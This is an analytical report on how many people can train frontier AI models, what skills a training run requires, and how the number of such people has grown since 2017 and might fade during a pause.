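# How many people can build frontier AI, and how fast that expertise would fade

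## What do people have to know to train a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text and code by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. A company makes such a model in a training run, a computation that often occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The company can buy the chips, but it also needs people who know how to train the model. Some of that knowledge is in papers and code, and some is in the habits of teams that have done the work before.

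The expertise pool is the set of people able to build frontier models. Its size affects how quickly a new company or country could reach the frontier. It also matters to proposals for a pause, an enforced halt to training more capable models. The pool might shrink during a pause of many years, so work might resume slowly even after it became legal again. How plausible that is depends first on what these people know.

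### One run from start to finish

Leading companies have become secretive about their methods, so the clearest view of a whole training run comes from groups that publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models and comes with the data, the code and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It competes mainly with other models whose parameters anyone can download, so the paper is a better guide to the steps of frontier training than to its scale.

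The work starts with data. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (generated by software). A data curator judges which sources will help, removes duplicates and junk, and keeps test questions out of the training text. The team says open releases disclose this part of the work less often than any other.

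A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so researchers settle the main choices on small models and extrapolate. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows how. The researchers trained many small models with budgets between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, found the best size at each budget, and fitted a power law for the best number of training tokens, N\*, given a budget C:

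N\*(C) = A·C<sup>α</sup>

The fitted α was 0.53, so training with ten times the computation should use about 3.4 times as many tokens. Meta then extended the line to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 3,800 times the largest test budget. At that budget, the line gave a model size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion.

This step takes experimental skill in knowing which results from small models will still hold in a large one, because some do not. A 2022 talk about an earlier Meta model, hosted by @Scale, a conference series for infrastructure engineers, covered the limits of transferring small-scale results, among other topics. The same problem arises with settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. The K2 Team fitted a rule for the learning rate across model sizes. Four of the team's models, the largest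 nearly ten times the size of the smallest, then followed almost the same curve of falling prediction error, which is a good sign that the settings had carried over.

Next, distributed-systems engineers spread the work over the cluster. No single chip can hold a frontier model, so Meta's engineers divided the work of training Llama 3 in four ways at once, splitting individual matrices, groups of layers, long stretches of text, and batches of training data. The splits that create the most traffic have to stay inside one server. Even after careful tuning, the chips delivered only 38 to 43% of their theoretical maximum. Splitting the work can also cause numerical problems, and Meta's engineers found several by comparing the model's prediction error under different arrangements.

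During training, the chips work in lockstep, so the failure of one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) can stop the whole job. Reliability engineers save regular snapshots, called checkpoints. When a machine breaks, they find it, swap it out and restart from the last checkpoint. Breakdowns become more frequent as clusters grow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's 16,000. The counts below come from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), except that those on K2 come from *LLM360 K2* (2025) and those on ByteRobust come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

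| Run or system | GPUs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | 480 | hardware trouble almost every week |
| OPT-175B | 992 | over 40 interruptions in two weeks |
| MegaScale | 12,288 | over 100 in several weeks |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 466 interruptions in 54 days |
| ByteRobust | 9,600 | 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months |

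Teams count faults differently, and ByteRobust's total covers every fault the system detected, including many that caused little delay. Useful training still took up 97% of those three months.

Pre-training, the work described so far, produces a model that can continue a text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. The K2 Team made five copies of its largest model and trained each by reinforcement learning in one domain, such as search or scientific reasoning. The copy attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. The team then merged the five copies into one model, which took minutes, and finished by training it on worked examples aimed at the remaining gaps. All this took 13.3 days of training time. Specialists at this step design the tasks and scoring programs, and must notice when a training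 recipe goes wrong. On the smallest K2 model, the mathematics recipe made the outputs lose their variety, and the team fixed this by alternating mathematics with coding.

Evaluation specialists test the model throughout. Their tests on the merged K2 model exposed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for running the model as an agent.

### What is on paper and what is not

A scaling formula is explicit knowledge, which a competent outsider can read and use. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams learn by doing or from colleagues, and that nobody has fully written down. The boundary between the two shifts over time, as the public record of training failures shows.

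In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that the training took at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months, and that over 100 machines were taken out of service. When the model's prediction error shot upwards, the engineers had to lower the learning rate and go back to an earlier checkpoint. They learned to choose a checkpoint where an internal number called the loss scale was still at least 1.0, and after which the signals in the last layer shrank instead of growing. They also tried a different optimisation method, but progress stalled and they switched back.

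Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full day-to-day training logbook, 114 pages written by the engineers on call. Technical notes entitled *OPT-175B* estimate from the published figures that the job was running only 52 to 59% of the time. A newcomer can now read what the engineers did on a given night, but still has to judge whether an odd-looking curve in their own run is the same problem.

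By Llama 3, software had taken over much of the routine part of the job, handling all but three of the run's 466 interruptions without significant manual intervention. Of those interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were not, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training. The fall from 35 manual restarts to three significant manual interventions is only indicative, because the measures differ, but it is large given that Llama 3 used about sixteen times as many chips.

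Knowing how to recover from an ordinary hardware failure no longer seems rare. Argonne National Laboratory's course slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), cover checkpointing and automatic restarts for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models. *LLM360 K2* describes a simple form of recovery, with four spare machines kept ready for a run on 60.

Faults that raise no alarm are harder to find. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from this cause in the Llama 3 figures, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. The problem's existence is well documented, but an engineer still has to suspect it before looking for it.

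The best-known case of such detective work comes from OpenAI, whose engineers described training GPT-4.5 in a discussion published in April 2025. The run kept crashing occasionally, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, and had several other symptoms that seemed to have separate causes. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the actual one "got the least votes", as quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary. It was a bug in torch.sum, the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a public software library that OpenAI's code relied on. GPT-4.5 happened to use a rare path through that function. An engineer found the faulty line by reading through the code, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

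The fault is now easy to write down, since it comes down to a line of code, but the skill of finding it is harder to record. The search took people who refused to ignore a rare crash and kept reading code after most of their colleagues had bet on something else. One of the engineers compared judging the health of a run from noisy signals to "reading tea leaves".

GPT-4.5 was also too big to train on any one of OpenAI's clusters, so the engineers had to use several. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a write-up by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, says it became essential to keep track of the run's state and make the network between the chips reliable. It does not explain how OpenAI did either.

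In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked two AI podcasters, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, what a state would still lack if it stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails for months. Wang thought it would lack expertise in running very large clusters, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Fanelli pointed to Anthropic, which had not matched GPT-4 at the time of the interview even though its founders came from OpenAI. Anthropic closed that gap long ago, so the example supports a delay rather than a lasting barrier.

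### Three ways to count

Three counts of the pool are useful, and they differ enormously in size:

- **Lead experts** are people who could direct a major part of a frontier training run.
- **Frontier technical staff** are the researchers and engineers who work on training models at the organisations that build frontier models.
- **AI developers** are everyone whose job is to design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems.

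An engineer who adapts a downloaded model to answer a bank's customers is an AI developer but is in neither of the narrower groups. Wang said the knowledge needed for that kind of adaptation is readily available.

Credits in technical reports give some idea of how few people lead the work. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists five people under technical leadership. It lists 14 under architecture, infrastructure and training method and 16 under the equivalent heading for post-training, with only one name on both lists. *K2-V2* (2025), on a predecessor of K2-Horizon, names 23 core contributors and credits two of them with concept, design and leadership.

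Smaller projects rely on a few generalists. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same four people under all five training tasks, from building the software to "emergency debugging". The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese project, lists 17 people, one of whom appears under ten of the eleven headings and is the only person credited with the post-training method. None of these models was at the frontier, and credits don't show who else could have led the work.

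The number of people a training run needs depends on whether somebody has done it before. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", as quoted by Deciphr AI. The same team estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4.

A training run also needs a combination of skills. If a run needs r<sub>k</sub> people with skill k, the pool contains n<sub>k</sub> of them, and nobody covers two skills, the number of complete teams can't exceed the smallest of the ratios n<sub>k</sub>/r<sub>k</sub>. As a hypothetical example, suppose a run needs ten data curators and five engineers who can keep a huge cluster running. A pool of 200 curators and 15 such engineers can staff three runs. It could still staff three after losing 100 curators, but only two after losing five engineers. Generalists and retraining soften the limit, but the total number of skilled people can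 still be a badly misleading guide to how many runs the pool can staff.

A headcount also misses most of the ways a pool of experts can decay. It does capture attrition, the loss of people through death, retirement or a change of career. People who move between rival laboratories do not count as attrition, because they stay in the pool and, as Wang observed, take their knowledge with them.

People can lose skills through lack of practice even if the headcount stays the same. This skill decay probably matters less for a rule for setting the learning rate, which anyone can look up, than for judging whether a noisy training curve looks healthy.

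Organisational forgetting is the loss of a team's or firm's productivity when work slows, stops or changes hands. It can happen even when every individual keeps their skills. OpenAI's machine-learning and systems engineers began designing GPT-4.5 together six to nine months before the training run started, and each side adjusted its plans to the other's limits. If the members of such a team leave for different jobs, they may lose the ability to design a model together while keeping their individual skills.

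A skill can become obsolete without anyone forgetting it, because the field moves on. The OPT engineers became experienced at rescuing training runs when the prediction error shot up. Less than three years later, Meta reported few such spikes in training Llama 3, and none that required intervention.

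## How many people can do it now?

Nobody keeps a register of people who can train frontier models, so every figure is an estimate. The table gives rough worldwide ranges for late 2026.

| Count | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead experts | 150 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Frontier technical staff | 3,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| AI developers | 1 million | 1.5 million | 3 million |

These estimates are judgements based on thin data from insiders' guesses, company headcounts, credits in technical reports, and jobs data. The true number of frontier technical staff has perhaps a four in five chance of falling within the estimated range. The chance is lower for lead experts, because informed people disagree about who counts as one, and for AI developers, because the most careful recent count covers only the United States.

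### Insiders' guesses

The smallest figures come from people who work in the industry or write about it. In a May 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times, eight sources' estimates of the number of elite AI researchers ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. A year later, Mealha's Euronews article *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* put the number of people who could build frontier systems at perhaps a few hundred, without giving a source.

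The figure of 1,000 often attributed to Naveen Rao came from a journalist's question. In an interview in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the journalist asked Rao, then vice-president of AI at the software company Databricks, whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he answered "Yeah".

Figures attributed to David Luan are similar: fewer than 1,000 people in all, of whom Luan would trust fewer than 150 with a very large amount of computing power. Luan was well placed to judge, having led research and engineering at OpenAI and the language-model effort at Google before heading Amazon's AGI lab (interview in Heath 2025, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*).

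These guesses roughly agree, but that is weak evidence for any of them because people in a small industry hear each other's numbers. Many of these people also gain if the number is small, since researchers negotiating pay and founders raising money both benefit from seeming irreplaceable. Reuters's sources said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received over $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was close to completing a record-breaking first funding round for a company with about 60 people and no product. Rao had sold a start-up to Databricks for $1.3 billion and was helping to recruit researchers.

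Still, the companies were spending their own money, so the scarcity was at least partly real. High pay does not show, however, that only a few people could do the work. Rao said that one researcher's ideas could change a whole product, and credited a single programmer's code with saving OpenAI $4 billion. When a slightly better decision is worth that much, a company will pay a fortune for the best candidate even if hundreds of others would do the job adequately. The insiders were therefore partly counting exceptional people. Whether work could resume after a pause depends on the number of adequate people, which is larger.

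The guesses also leave out many of the engineers. Rao said that building the software and cloud systems needed to scale up a model took "infrastructure talent" rather than AI talent, and that the pool of people with those skills was growing. Even an accurate estimate of the number of researchers therefore understates how many people can build frontier AI.

### Company headcounts

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports the figure. It is more reliable than a number leaked to a journalist because a company faces legal liability for false statements in such a filing.

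Headcounts are hard to compare across AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of these companies, gathers staff numbers from company statements and press reports, and looks for figures that cover full-time, permanent employees. For Google, it uses the headcount of the main AI division, Google DeepMind. That leaves out support staff elsewhere in Google, whose counterparts at OpenAI are counted, and can also miss people outside the division who work on AI.

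Outsourcing also distorts the numbers, because a company that employs its own data labellers looks larger without having more people who can train a model. In March 2026 xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, the work of producing and labelling examples for training. Its rivals mostly left that work to contractors, or at least advertised it less openly.

The people who can build frontier AI are hard to count, mainly because most employees of an AI company do not train models. They sell software, help customers use it, write contracts or run the offices. Companies do not publish the share who work on training, so analysts have looked for clues in job advertisements.

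### Why vacancies can't stand in for staff

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted leading developers' open roles by type in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, after rising sharply over the previous year.

Denain and Hutcheson warn that vacancies describe the people a company wants, who may be quite different from its current staff. It would therefore be wrong to multiply Anthropic's 5,300 employees by 12% and conclude that it has 636 researchers. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. One advertisement for a research engineer could lead to ten hires or none.

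Some advertisements also stay up for years. On 21 August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page on a small job-tracking site, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI. One, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. An advertisement like that may be kept open for any strong candidate who applies, and we can't infer much from it about how many people already do the job.

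Even if vacancies predicted hiring perfectly, they would describe only the newest employees. Anthropic had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024, so it added about 4,360 in 21 months. Suppose a share s of the original staff were researchers, and 12% of the additions were. Ignoring departures, the research share in September 2026 would be:

(940 × s + 4,360 × 0.12) / 5,300

The result is 19% if half the original staff were researchers, 15% if 30% were, and 22% if 70% were. The true share may be higher, because a year earlier sales made up less of Anthropic's hiring and research probably made up more.

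The research category is also a poor fit for this count, because it includes people who study finished models and never train one, and it may leave out the engineers who keep the clusters running, who do belong among frontier technical staff. Other jobs are borderline. Anthropic was hiring people to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and some of these jobs also involved managing outside suppliers. An engineer who designs the environments is shaping the model, but one who mostly manages suppliers probably isn't. People who work on training therefore plausibly make up 15 to 35% of staff, with 25% as the midpoint.

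### A worked estimate of frontier technical staff

The estimate multiplies total staff by the share who work on training. Anthropic's headcount is the only reported figure in the table below, and the rest are assumptions.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI together | 12,000 | 17,000 | 24,000 |
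| Model-building teams at Chinese developers | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Other developers near the frontier | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total staff | 20,800 | 29,800 | 42,300 |
| Share who work on training | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Frontier technical staff | 3,120 | 7,450 | 14,805 |

The second row is based on an assumed average of 3,000, 4,250 or 6,000 people at each of the four companies. These averages range from a little over half Anthropic's size to slightly above it. The third row covers developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, along with the model teams of ByteDance and Alibaba. Including them requires a slightly loose definition of "frontier". Dropping the third and fourth rows would limit the count to the companies with the very best models and lower the middle estimate to about 5,600.

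Total staff and the training share add about equally to the uncertainty, since the high value of each is a little over twice the low value. The answer would be at either extreme only if both were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the likely range narrows to about 4,000 to 12,000. The wider range is safer because it also allows for disagreement about borderline jobs. Better staff figures for two or three of the largest companies would improve the estimate more than further argument about the rest.

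Contributor lists, which name the people credited with a model, offer a rough check. They exclude the sales force, so they should come closer to the right group than a headcount does. But each developer has its own rules for credit, and it is hard to infer much about staffing at OpenAI or Google from the short lists of small open projects. A company may also credit people who only supplied some data or reviewed a draft, and a researcher who changes jobs can appear on two companies' lists.

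GPT-4.5, which took hundreds of people, is the most useful case here because it was at the frontier. Suppose the five American companies in the table, the six Chinese ones named above, and Amazon each have 200 to 800 people working on training. The total for these 12 developers is then 2,400 to 9,600. This range overlaps with most of the main estimate and doesn't depend on any company's total staff, but it assumes that "hundreds" means 200 to 800. The upper half of the range is more believable because GPT-4.5 is now an old model and the company that built it has kept hiring.

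### How many could lead?

Lead experts are harder to count, because you can't tell from a job title whether someone could direct a major part of a training run. One approach is to count the positions they would fill. The work described in the previous section has about six major parts: data, small-scale experiments, spreading the work across chips, reliability, post-training and evaluation. One lead for each part at each of 12 developers makes about 72 positions.

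Each position needs one leader, but a developer usually has more than one person who could fill it. If each position had two capable people, there would be 144 lead experts. With five there would be 360, and with ten, 720. These multiples are also assumptions, and the larger companies surely have more capable people for each position than the smaller ones. Still, the totals fall within the range that Reuters's sources gave, and the lowest is close to Luan's figure for people who could be given a very large amount of computing power.

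The table at the start of this section extends the upper end to 1,000 because the calculation misses people who could lead but have never had the chance, and people who no longer work for an AI developer. In September 2025, for example, Rao was planning to leave the top AI job at Databricks to start a company making a new kind of computer, according to Bloomberg's *Databricks AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* (2025). People who make such a move keep the relevant experience, at least for a while.

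The count also depends on how the work is organised. Luan told Heath that a frontier lab's real job was to build a "factory" that repeatedly produces better models. If that is right, some of the ability to train a model is in the lab's software and routines, and an adequate leader inside a good lab may achieve more than a brilliant one outside it. An estimate of 350 people would then overstate how many could lead such work from scratch.

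### Half a million American AI developers

The widest count is based on much better data. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States, or about 0.3% of American workers, were building AI systems in March 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the paper in June 2026.

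Their definition closely matches the widest count, and it excludes people who only use AI tools in another job. The researchers also wrote rules for unclear roles. A job that directly contributes to the technical development of an AI system counts even if it requires no specialised AI skills, so some project managers are included. If it is unclear whether a job contributes directly, it counts only if it clearly requires those skills.

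Rathinam and Kinoshita then trained a classifier, a program that sorts job advertisements into the two groups:

1. Experts read 1,023 advertisements and marked 230 of them as AI development jobs.
2. The researchers wrote more than 60 labelling rules. Some looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines". Others asked a language model to judge the duties, so that a business analyst helping to develop an AI product counted and one building ordinary dashboards did not.
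3. A statistical model weighed the rules against each other and used them to label 50,000 advertisements.
4. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those labels and tested it on 108 advertisements that people had labelled by hand.
5. They ran it on 484.6 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, and it picked out about 1.6 million.

Based on the published error rates, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs in the test and wrongly included 7 of the 63 others. The paper's results table swaps the sizes of these two groups. If the error rates were the same everywhere, correcting for them would lower the estimate from 519,000 to about 467,000.

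The classifier made seven mistakes in 63 advertisements, but that 11% error rate can't have held across the full set. It would have produced over 50 million false matches, and the classifier found only 1.6 million matches in total. The 63 must have been much harder to classify than ordinary advertisements, perhaps because many of them mentioned AI. So the test shows that the classifier can handle difficult cases fairly well, but it does not give the error rate for the full set.

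Advertisements alone do not give a number of workers, so the last step combines them with employment data. For each occupation, the researchers multiplied the number of people employed by the share of advertisements that were for AI development:

AI developers = sum over occupations of (people employed × AI share of advertisements)

Over the whole period, 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers were for AI development, compared with 52% of those for data scientists. If an occupation had 1,000 workers and half its advertisements were for AI development, it would add 500 to the total.

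This method assumes that people in an occupation do the mix of work its job advertisements describe. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI jobs. The same weakness makes vacancies a poor guide to research staff at Anthropic, although here the error may be in the opposite direction. When AI work is growing within an occupation, recent advertisements will include more of it than existing jobs do, and the method will count too many people. The estimate also misses workers with no online profile, but there can't be many of them in this field.

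The definition of an AI worker affects the count more than any of these errors. CSET's earlier, much broader method classified whole occupations as AI-related. Applied to the same data, it would give nearly 28 million American AI workers, 54 times as many. This gap is a good reason to distrust any figure for the "AI workforce" given without a definition.

Extending the estimate to the whole world requires an assumption about the United States' share of AI developers. If it has half of them, the world total is about 1 million. A third would make the total about 1.6 million, and a fifth would make it about 2.6 million. Rounding the top figure up to 3 million leaves a little room for error in the American count. CSET's *China's AI Workforce* analysed 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements, but it used the older, broader categories, so its results can't simply be added to the new ones.

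By the middle estimate, the five large American companies have about 5,600 frontier technical staff, equal to roughly 1% of the country's AI developers. The other 99% have related skills, and some could presumably learn what they lack, but most have never worked on a model near the frontier.

### Where they are

In the middle estimate, five American companies have three-quarters of the frontier technical staff and Chinese developers have about a sixth. Those shares follow from the assumed headcounts, so they are only a rough guide. Job advertisements give better evidence of which cities the work is in, but little evidence of how many people already work there.

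*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) compared six Chinese developers with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. About 85% of the American developers' advertised jobs were in San Francisco. The Chinese jobs were more spread out. Of the advertisements that gave a location, 63% listed Beijing and 93% listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai.

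London has long been the main exception to this American and Chinese concentration, because DeepMind began there. In August 2026 Google was moving its AI leadership to Mountain View and some of the London staff were leaving, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google said London was still an important hub. If the leaders move and much of the technical staff stays, Britain will lose a larger share of its lead experts than of its technical staff as a whole.

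The American developers also ask job applicants for more experience than the Chinese ones do. Wu and colleagues found averages of 5.5 and 1.6 years. Part of that gap comes from advertisements that gave no figure, but among those that gave one, the averages were still 5.5 and 3.4 years. Nearly a fifth of open engineering jobs at the Chinese developers were for students or recent graduates. A Chinese team may therefore have fewer experienced people than an American team of the same size. American employers may also be asking for more experience than the work needs.

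People move easily between firms, so each company's share of the pool can change quickly. Murati recruited 20 people from OpenAI before announcing a new company in February 2025. Luan has since left Amazon after less than two years, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

Some of these people work at companies that are easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues point to Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, which has built its own language model with 560 billion parameters. They say it is more common in China than in the United States for companies outside the AI industry to build good models from scratch. So the assumed figure of 5,000 staff at Chinese developers could easily be too low.

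## How has the number grown since 2017?

The best-known 2017 estimates of AI talent differ by a factor of 30 or more because they count different people. Element AI, a Montreal start-up, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research. That figure spread through an October 2017 New York Times story, which Gulf News republished as *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*. In December, the research institute of the Chinese internet company Tencent put the number of AI "researchers and practitioners" at 300,000.

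About 100,000 of the 300,000 people in Tencent's figure were still studying, according to *Tencent says there are only 300,000 AI engineers worldwide*. The institute gave little detail about its method. It also thought that fewer than 1,000 people could steer AI research, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*.

Element AI was more open about its method in February 2018. Its earlier estimate of "fewer than 10,000" had counted only people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). It now searched LinkedIn for people with a PhD, coding skills and terms such as "deep learning" in their profiles, and found 22,000. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) includes a still higher estimate from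 the AI firm Diffbot.

| Estimate | Number | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2017 | under 1,000 | those able to steer AI research |
| Element AI, 2018 | 5,000 | those publishing and presenting at the cutting edge |
| Element AI, 2017 | under 10,000 | those active at academic conferences |
| Element AI, 2018 | 22,000 | PhD holders with AI skills, limited by date of PhD |
| Element AI, 2018 | up to 90,000 | the same without the date limit |
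| Tencent, 2017 | 200,000 | researchers and practitioners with jobs |
| Diffbot, by 2019 | over 700,000 | anyone skilled in machine learning |

Sources disagree about which PhDs the 22,000 includes. IndustryWeek says the search covered people who earned their PhDs since 2015. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* says "no later than 2015", to allow for work experience. IndustryWeek's version fits the numbers better, because dropping its limit would add decades of older PhDs, enough to explain a jump to 90,000. If that version is right, the 22,000 were mostly recent graduates.

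Comparing an old estimate with a new one can give very different growth rates, depending on which old estimate is used. Going from Tencent's estimate of 200,000 workers to the middle estimate of 1.5 million AI developers in 2026 implies growth of 25% a year, while starting from Diffbot's 700,000 implies about 10%. It is safer to track one measure over time. This can be done, with difficulty, for company staff, names on papers and the number of organisations doing large training runs.

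### Company staff

Epoch AI's records give OpenAI 52 employees in 2016. The number comes from a tax form that counts everyone employed during the year, so it may be slightly above the year-end headcount. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500, as Tetley (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. The growth rate and doubling time follow from these two numbers and the 9.2 years between them:

annual growth = (4,500 / 52)<sup>1/9.2</sup> − 1 = 62%

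doubling time = 9.2 × ln 2 / ln(4,500 / 52) = 1.4 years, or 17 months

Most of the increase is recent. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, according to The Information, so it had grown by about 38% a year until then. Over the next three years it grew by more than 120% a year, doubling about every ten months. It planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, which would raise the ten-year growth rate only to about 65% a year.

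Anthropic has grown even faster from a later start. It went from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, then to roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Its headcount tripled each year on average, though growth has slowed a little, from 3.5-fold in 2023 to about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024.

Google's growth is harder to track. DeepMind had about 50 people when Google bought it in 2014 and 400 in 2016. Google later merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, which raised DeepMind's headcount but added no one to the expertise pool. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of staff, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*.

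If we assume that Google Brain had between zero and 400 people in 2016 and that Google DeepMind has 4,000 to 7,000 now, the total for the three developers rose from 450–850 to 13,800–16,800 in about nine and a half years. That is growth of 34 to 46% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years. It is slower than either start-up's growth because Google already had a large group in 2016.

The dates are imprecise too. Epoch AI warns that a headcount reported on one day may be months old. If OpenAI's headcount of 4,500 dated from six months earlier, its annual growth rate would be 67% instead of 62%. A six-month error has a small effect over nine years but could badly distort a rate calculated over one year.

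### How much of that was sales?

OpenAI had little to sell in 2016 but now has a large sales operation. In early 2025, sales and related work made up 18% of its vacancies and 17% of Anthropic's, according to Denain and Hutcheson, and both shares rose sharply over the next year. Many of these jobs are technical. Roles helping customers use AI grew from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's vacancies and from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's. People in these roles may write code full-time but never work on training a model.

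As a rough correction, suppose 80% of OpenAI's staff worked on training models in 2016, when it was a research lab, and 25% do now. The number doing that work would have risen from about 42 to about 1,125, growing 43% a year and doubling every 23 months. Sales and other hiring would then account for nearly a third of the 62% annual growth in total staff. The 80% is a guess, but a lower starting share would bring the corrected rate closer to 62%.

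### Names on papers

The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, had eight authors. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31, and its 2023 GPT-4 report credited about 280 people. Meta named over 500 people for Llama 3 in 2024, and DeepSeek named about 200 for V3 in December 2024. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors.

The growth rate depends heavily on which model ends the comparison. It is 54% a year (doubling every 19 months) if the comparison ends with DeepSeek-V3, 79% (14 months) with Llama 3, and 108% (11 months) with Gemini 2.5. The Transformer paper is also a strange starting point, because it described a small translation model that a few people could train.

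Author lists have grown much faster than the teams behind them, as OpenAI's two reports show. If the company grew steadily between 2016 and early 2023, it had about 156 employees when the GPT-3 paper came out, and the 31 authors were equal to 20% of them. The 280 people credited for GPT-4 were equal to 75% of its 375 employees. The list became nine times as long, which breaks down as follows:

9.0 = 2.4 (growth in staff) × 3.8 (growth in the share named)

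Most of the increase came from companies crediting a larger share of their staff. The GPT-4 credits include people who worked on legal matters, pricing and communications. DeepSeek's list has headings for data annotation and for business and compliance. Meta credited anyone who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project's duration. These are reasonable ways to share credit, but they make the lists a poor measure of how many people can train a model.

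### Organisations

The number of organisations that have done a very large training run might be a better guide to experience, since each run needs people to lead it. A common threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was the first well-known model above it. At least seven organisations had probably passed it by the end of 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia. The list is uncertain because most of them don't publish how much computation they used.

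If 12 organisations have passed the threshold by late 2026, the number will have grown from one to 12 in 3.7 years. That is about 96% a year, or a doubling every 12 months, but a growth rate that starts from a single organisation means very little. Growth from seven to 12 in two years is only 31% a year.

A fixed threshold also gets easier to reach. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the computation used in the largest training run had been growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run today would be about a tenth of the largest run in 18 months. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The paper projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

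Epoch AI also counted models trained with more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run at the time. That number grew by only 11% a year from 2010, doubling every 6.6 years. The trend line reaches 11 models in 2030, which implies about three in 2017 and seven in 2026. The trend is weak, and three was the typical number in any year. One developer can train several of these models, so the number of organisations near the frontier was probably even lower.

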